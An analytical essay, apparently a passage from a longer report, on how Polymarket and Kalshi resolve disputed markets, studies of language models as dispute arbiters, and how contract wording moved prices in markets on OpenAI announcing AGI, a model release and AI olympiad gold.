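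Like the vote on the mineral deal, the vote on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025 angered traders. More than $200 million had been traded on the question. Zelenskyy wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and people disagreed about whether that was a suit. The result of the vote was NO. Hart Lambur, UMA's co-founder, rejected claims of manipulation. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote*, citing WIRED, reports that Polymarket itself described one of these two rulings as wrong.

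Another dispute arose in 2026 over a May sale of Bitcoin by Strategy, a company known for its huge Bitcoin holdings. The Defiant put the size of the dispute at $85 million and quoted a critic who accused large holders of using ambiguous rules to save their own positions. The rules of an AGI market could easily be ambiguous about timing. If the deadline was New Year's Eve and a company revealed in February that it had been running an AGI system since December, the outcome would depend on whether the rules required the system to exist by the deadline or to be publicly known by then.

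Sometimes even honest voters have no good answer. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) mentions the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, which ended with two declared winners when the market on it could accept only one. A market on which company will reach AGI first would have the same problem if two companies announced AGI on the same day.

Scott Alexander thinks most disputes come from honest ambiguity of this kind, while a July 2026 lawsuit claims that the process can be manipulated. The count in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* partly supports Alexander, since more than half of the votes ended in "too early", and proposing an outcome too early usually reflects impatience rather than fraud. But the count gives a $5,000 market the same weight as an $85 million one, and anyone planning to manipulate a vote would pick a market with a lot of money in it and rules vague enough to provide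 an excuse. Most disputes could therefore come from honest ambiguity even if some votes on the largest markets were manipulated.

The number of disputes is growing. By mid-May 2026, more than 1,150 Polymarket markets had gone to arbitration that year, more than in all of 2025. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the process "messy" and indicated that improvements are coming.

### Language models as arbiters

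One proposed improvement is to let AI models help with the rulings. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five language models on 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had since resolved. The models could search the web but were told to use only information from before UMA's decision. Each model judged each market three times, and the majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1's answers matched the official result in 232 markets (89.6%). Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were close behind, and the two OpenAI models scored 78% and 71%.

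These scores measure agreement with UMA rather than accuracy, so a model that answered NO on the mineral deal would lose a point. The sample also includes markets disputed only once. Many of these were probably settled by an unchallenged second proposal without a token vote, and those are likely to be easier. Telling a model to ignore later information is also less effective than filtering that information out.

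Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict which markets would be disputed. They mixed 549 disputed markets with 549 undisputed ones and showed four models only the rules and dates. The best got 57% right, against 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes arise mainly from messy events and late or conflicting evidence, and that clear wording makes little difference. That seems too strong, because bad wording could cause disputes even if the models failed to spot it. The dispute over whether Zelenskyy wore a suit, for example, was about what the word "suit" meant.

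In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) tested whether several models resolve markets more accurately than one. Kota gave GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B the same date-filtered search results for 1,189 resolved questions from Kalshi, where a company team makes the rulings. DeepSeek alone was right 82.4% of the time. Combining the three models' separate answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 83.4%. The gain was small because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

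When the models debated, accuracy fell to about 76%, lower than any single model's, because a model that was confident and wrong could lead the others to abandon correct answers. UMA's human voters argue on Discord before they vote, so they may have the same problem, although Kota did not test people.

Kota recommends using AI rulings only when all the models agree with high confidence. These cases made up 47% of the questions, and the rulings were 97.9% accurate, with about 12 mistakes in 560. People would decide the rest, which would very likely include a question about AGI. Accuracy was above 92% for sports and finance but below 67% for questions about companies, and the set included only ten questions on science and technology. Newer models would probably do better than those in either study, but someone would still need to tell them which definition of AGI to apply.

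### What changes under Protocol V2

Polymarket planned to open new markets from November 2026 under Protocol V2, a new set of blockchain programs for holding and settling bets. These markets still go to UMA. In July, the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) audited the program that connects them to UMA and described the same sequence of bond, challenge window, replacement round and token vote. According to Polymarket's documentation at the end of November, its prediction markets still go to UMA, except for short-term bets on whether a price will go up or down, which use an automatic price feed.

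V2 also allows Polymarket's administrator or an arbitrator, rather than the token holders, to settle a market. OpenZeppelin's audit found a flaw that could have left some markets unable to send a new request to UMA, so that only the administrator or an arbitrator could have resolved them. UMA's developers fixed it. The audit found no critical or high-severity problems, but it assumed that everyone with special access would act honestly, and it did not review the token vote, which it treated as a trusted system. The audit is therefore reassuring about bugs but has little bearing on whether large holders can manipulate a ruling.

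The new program also sets no limit on how long a market can stay unresolved. If voters kept answering "too early", or if the account authorised to settle the market never did so, traders would have to sell their shares or wait for staff at UMA or Polymarket to step in.

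## How wording moved prices in AGI and AI-milestone markets

For each year since 2024, Polymarket has listed a contract on whether OpenAI will announce that it has created AGI. OpenAI made no such announcement in 2024 or 2025, so nobody had to interpret the rules closely. Then, in September 2026, OpenAI's president told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era".

### Three years of betting on an announcement

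The 2024 contract was the busiest. According to Polycoach's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?*, it had $907,000 in volume and resolved NO on December 31, 2024. The biggest loser lost all of the roughly $31,000 they spent on YES, and the biggest winner made $47,000 on NO. Volume for the 2025 contract fell to $358,000, according to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades. The price of YES fell from 27 cents earlier that year to 0.1 cents in the last trades.

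The 2026 contract, Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025), opened on October 28, 2025. By mid-May, it was priced at 14%, with less than $69,000 traded. The price was 12% on June 3.

The price had peaked at about 33% earlier in the spring, and no news clearly explains why. In April, OpenAI published five principles for governing AGI, and around the same time it renegotiated its deal with Microsoft to remove the clauses that AGI would have triggered. Either might have prompted some buying, though neither was a claim that AGI existed. One determined buyer could also have moved the price, since trading appears to have been thin. Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* shows $10 of trading in 24 hours on a day in May. In June, 25 entries in Struct's trade list covered six days and totaled less than $300. By contrast, The Information reported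 that bets on a single OpenAI model release had reached nearly $10 million in late 2025.

### What the rule leaves open

The contract pays YES if OpenAI or "an official representative of the company" announces by December 31, 2026 that it has created an AGI. The 2025 rule was the same apart from the year. Neither rule defines AGI or requires the claim to be true.

Polymarket also doesn't define an official representative. A president or a press officer must be one, but a researcher is harder to classify. When an OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, research scientist Alexander Wei announced it in his own words. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* reproduces the announcement. If Wei posted next week that his team had built AGI, traders could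 point to that precedent. A small Manifold market, copied in Mantic's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, was a little more specific, listing press releases, blog posts and statements from "key executives" as acceptable evidence. It resolved NO in August 2025.

The deadline is ambiguous too. "Announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence (AGI) by December 31" could mean that the announcement must come by then, or that the AGI must exist by then. The title's wording, "announces… before 2027", favours the first reading, but on Polymarket the rules take precedence over the title. If OpenAI declared in January 2027 that a model from the previous autumn was AGI, holders of YES shares could argue that the market should resolve YES, provided it had not already resolved.

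The contract's "primary" source is official information from OpenAI, but "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used". ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* classifies this as "multiple sources, no tie-break". If newspapers reported that OpenAI had declared AGI and OpenAI's press office denied it, the word "primary" would favour the company, but the rule doesn't settle the conflict. Orrery's automatic check nevertheless rated the contract's resolution risk as low.

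The commentary on Polymarket's own page is misleading. It attributes the low price partly to current models falling short of AGI benchmarks and partly to the need for an independent panel to verify any AGI claim, but the market's rule includes neither benchmarks nor a panel.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At a press briefing beforehand, Greg Brockman, the company's president, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked the arrival of AGI. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He closed by saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*,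 takes these quotations from a report in The New Stack and adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was also describing the launch as a moment people would recognise in hindsight.

A trader holding YES shares could make a decent case. Brockman is plainly an official representative and was speaking at an official briefing about a particular model. The rule doesn't require the announcement to be formal, so his refusal to make a formal declaration needn't matter. If the AGI era has begun, somebody must have built an AGI, and Brockman was there to present OpenAI's model. Asked whether Astra could herald AGI, he said, "I think it might be about this model". Press coverage could also supply some of the consensus the rule allows for. The headline of International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) describes the company as marking the beginning of the "AGI era".

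The case for NO is stronger. The rule requires OpenAI to announce that it *has created* an AGI, and Brockman never said that. "Not unreasonable to feel" describes an attitude, and "might" expresses uncertainty. Most importantly, he didn't say yes when a reporter gave him the chance. Siegler, who mocked the remarks as marketing, could only summarise Brockman's answer as "yes-ish". Headlines about an era are also poor evidence that OpenAI announced a system.

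If the remarks had gone to a vote in September, UMA's voters could easily have chosen "too early", because OpenAI still had almost four months to make a clearer statement. But there is no known proposal or dispute over the remarks, and no known clear record of how the price reacted. At the start of December the deadline was still a few weeks away.

The bond may have helped deter YES proposals. Suppose someone thinks a YES proposal has a 10% chance of succeeding and that their shares will otherwise expire worthless. Since a failed proposal costs $750, they would need about 6,750 shares to break even (0.10 × $6,750 = 0.90 × $750). At 13 cents each, those shares cost nearly $880. Most of the June trades were for less than $20, so few people can have had that much at stake. Anyone who did would also have needed a proposer on Polymarket's approved list to act for them.

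The change to the Microsoft deal could make a clearer statement from OpenAI more or less likely. OpenAI no longer has a contractual reason to declare AGI, but it also has less to lose by talking loosely about it. Brockman's briefing looks like an example of the second effect, and this rule is worst at handling loose statements.

### The same price from different beliefs

Traders can arrive at a price of 13 cents for very different reasons, because the price is the chance that AGI exists and the market resolves YES, plus the chance that AGI doesn't exist and the market resolves YES anyway.

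Take two invented traders, Ana and Ben. Ana gives AGI a 30% chance by the deadline but expects OpenAI to be cautious about saying so. She puts the chance of a YES ruling at 35% if AGI exists and 3% if it doesn't:

0.30 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.03 = 0.126.

Ben gives AGI only a 5% chance. He is almost sure that OpenAI would announce the real thing, and also thinks it might well announce something that isn't:

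0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.085 = 0.126.

Both would pay about 13 cents, although Ana thinks AGI six times as likely as Ben does.

Anyone who wants to recover a probability of AGI from the price has to run this calculation backwards. If t is the chance of a YES ruling when AGI exists and f is the chance when it doesn't, then

P(AGI) = (price − f) / (t − f).

At a price of 13 cents, with t fixed at 90%, the answer depends heavily on f. These values are illustrative as well.

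| Chance of YES without AGI (f) | Implied chance of AGI |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14% |
| 5% | 9% |
| 8.5% | 6% |
| 12% | 1% |

Nobody can measure f. Reasonable people who listened to Brockman could choose any of these values for it, and the choice changes the answer by a factor of ten.

The price can even fall when a trader becomes more confident about AGI. If Astra impresses Ana enough, she might raise her estimate of the chance of AGI from 30% to 50%. But if the briefing also convinces her that OpenAI will keep its language vague, she might lower the chance of a YES ruling if AGI exists from 35% to 15%. Her price would then fall from 13 cents to 9 (0.50 × 0.15 + 0.50 × 0.03 = 0.09).

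### Kalshi's upside-down ladder

Kalshi has a set of contracts on whether any company will announce AGI, which differ only in their deadlines. On September 21, 2026, YES cost 77 cents for an announcement before October 2028 and 46 cents for one before 2031. Those prices can't both be right, because any announcement before October 2028 is also before 2031, so the contract with the later deadline should cost at least as much.

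In principle, a trader with no opinion about AGI could make money from this by buying YES on the 2031 deadline for 46 cents and NO on the October 2028 deadline for 23 cents, a total of 69 cents.

| First announcement | NO, before October 2028 | YES, before 2031 | Total payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2028 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| From October 2028 to the end of 2030 | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Later or never | $1 | $0 | $1 |

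If Kalshi applies the same rules to both contracts, the pair pays at least $1, for a profit of at least 31 cents before fees.

Forgone interest on money tied up in a bet, a common explanation for odd long-term prices, accounts for only a small part of this gap. Whatever happens, one of the two contracts should pay its dollar by about October 2028, roughly two years after the snapshot. A trader who wants 5% a year would pay up to about 91 cents for that dollar, so a gap of 9 cents could persist. Buying both contracts for 69 cents would return at least about 20% a year, which should attract buyers.

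Thin trading is a better explanation, because traders may not have been able to buy or sell at the displayed prices. Suppose the best offers on the 2031 contract were 30 cents from a buyer and 62 cents from a seller, and those on the 2028 contract were 55 and 99 cents. The midpoints would be exactly 46 and 77 cents. But a trader would have to pay 62 cents for YES on 2031 and 45 cents for NO on 2028, or $1.07 for a pair that might return only $1. Displayed prices based on old trades could be misleading in the same way.

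In markets with regular trading, a later deadline is seldom priced as far below an earlier one as the 31 cents seen on Kalshi. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) examined 282 deadline ladders on geopolitical events on Polymarket, using only contracts that had traded in the previous three days. A later deadline was more than 2 cents cheaper than an earlier one on 0.6% of days, counting each ladder separately.

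Their method also helps in reading a ladder that is in order. Dividing the price for an early deadline by the price for the latest one gives the chance that the event happens by the early deadline *if* it happens by the latest. In April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* showed 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Traders therefore gave OpenAI about a one-in-three chance (15/44) of announcing AGI before 2027 if it was going to do so before 2030.

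Fan and colleagues found that such timing estimates deserve less trust than the overall probability. Only about an eighth of the information in the prices they studied was about when an event would happen, and the rest was about whether it would. One day before the first reports, prices favoured YES for only 56% of the geopolitical events that occurred, compared with all 51 of the scheduled central-bank decisions. An AGI announcement is more like a surprise military strike than an interest-rate meeting, although a company can schedule its own press briefing.

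### Astra's limited release

Another market on Astra, Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026), had much tighter wording. It opened on August 1, the day OpenAI disclosed the model, with separate deadlines from mid-August to the end of October. To count, the model had to be open to the general public. An open beta or an open waiting list qualified, but a closed beta or any private access did not.

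In mid-August, after OpenAI slowed the model's release because of its hacking abilities, traders gave it a 40% chance of coming out by September 15 and a 78% chance by September 30. A few days later, the figures were 59% and 72%, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026). Traders now thought a release by the end of September was slightly less likely, but that if it came, it would probably come by September 15 (82%, up from 51%).

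OpenAI launched Astra on September 3, but only for a limited number of organisations. International Business Times reported that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it "soon", under a headline that began "OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model". The launch didn't yet count as a release under Polymarket's rule, which required public access. 商傳媒 had told readers that contracts would settle by OpenAI's official release date, leaving out this condition, which mattered most. Anyone who bought YES because of the launch still needed OpenAI to open the model to the public before their deadline. Coverage of the launch doesn't make clear how the markets with September deadlines were finally resolved.

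The rule covers many possibilities, including the exact name "GPT-6 Astra". But one sentence requires OpenAI to announce public access, while the next also accepts a model that is publicly accessible and labelled on its website. If OpenAI had released a model without announcing it just before a deadline, the outcome could have depended on which sentence voters preferred.

### Olympiad gold without a medal

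In July 2025, AI models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* describes their gold medals as unofficial. OpenAI claimed "gold medal-level performance", which is slightly different from a gold medal.

That difference mattered on Polymarket, where people had traded about $1 million on whether an AI would win IMO gold in 2025. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* reproduces the rule, which names two outside AI competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, as the sources for resolution. The market could resolve YES only if one of them showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize. The company results did not meet that condition, and the market ended with NO at 99.9 cents. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* relied on the IMO Grand Challenge and on XTX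 Markets, the trading firm behind the AIMO Prize, so its traders faced the same problem.

Manifold had a more popular version of the market, with about 2,900 traders. Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* shows it at 45% before it resolved. One user who bet on gold there reported a small profit after the July results. Someone who made the same correct forecast on Polymarket and held their shares to the end would have lost their whole stake.

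Another Polymarket contract paid YES if none of five AI milestones, including IMO gold, happened. According to Struct's *Nothing ever happens AI edition*, the rule counted only events from September 19 to the end of 2025. That year's Olympiad had taken place in July, so the gold condition already had almost no chance of being met when trading opened. YES finished at 99.9 cents.

Polymarket reused the two-competition rule for 2026. In June, before the contest, YES traded at 82 cents in Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*. In July, AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu earned perfect scores from official IMO graders. By late August, YES was between 15% and 22% in Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*.

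So the price fell by about three quarters after AI achieved a gold-medal score. Volume was only around $10,000, and some of the June buyers may not have read the rule. But by August it was clear that AI could get a gold-medal score, so the remaining 15 to 22 cents was almost entirely a bet on whether the result would count under Polymarket's wording.
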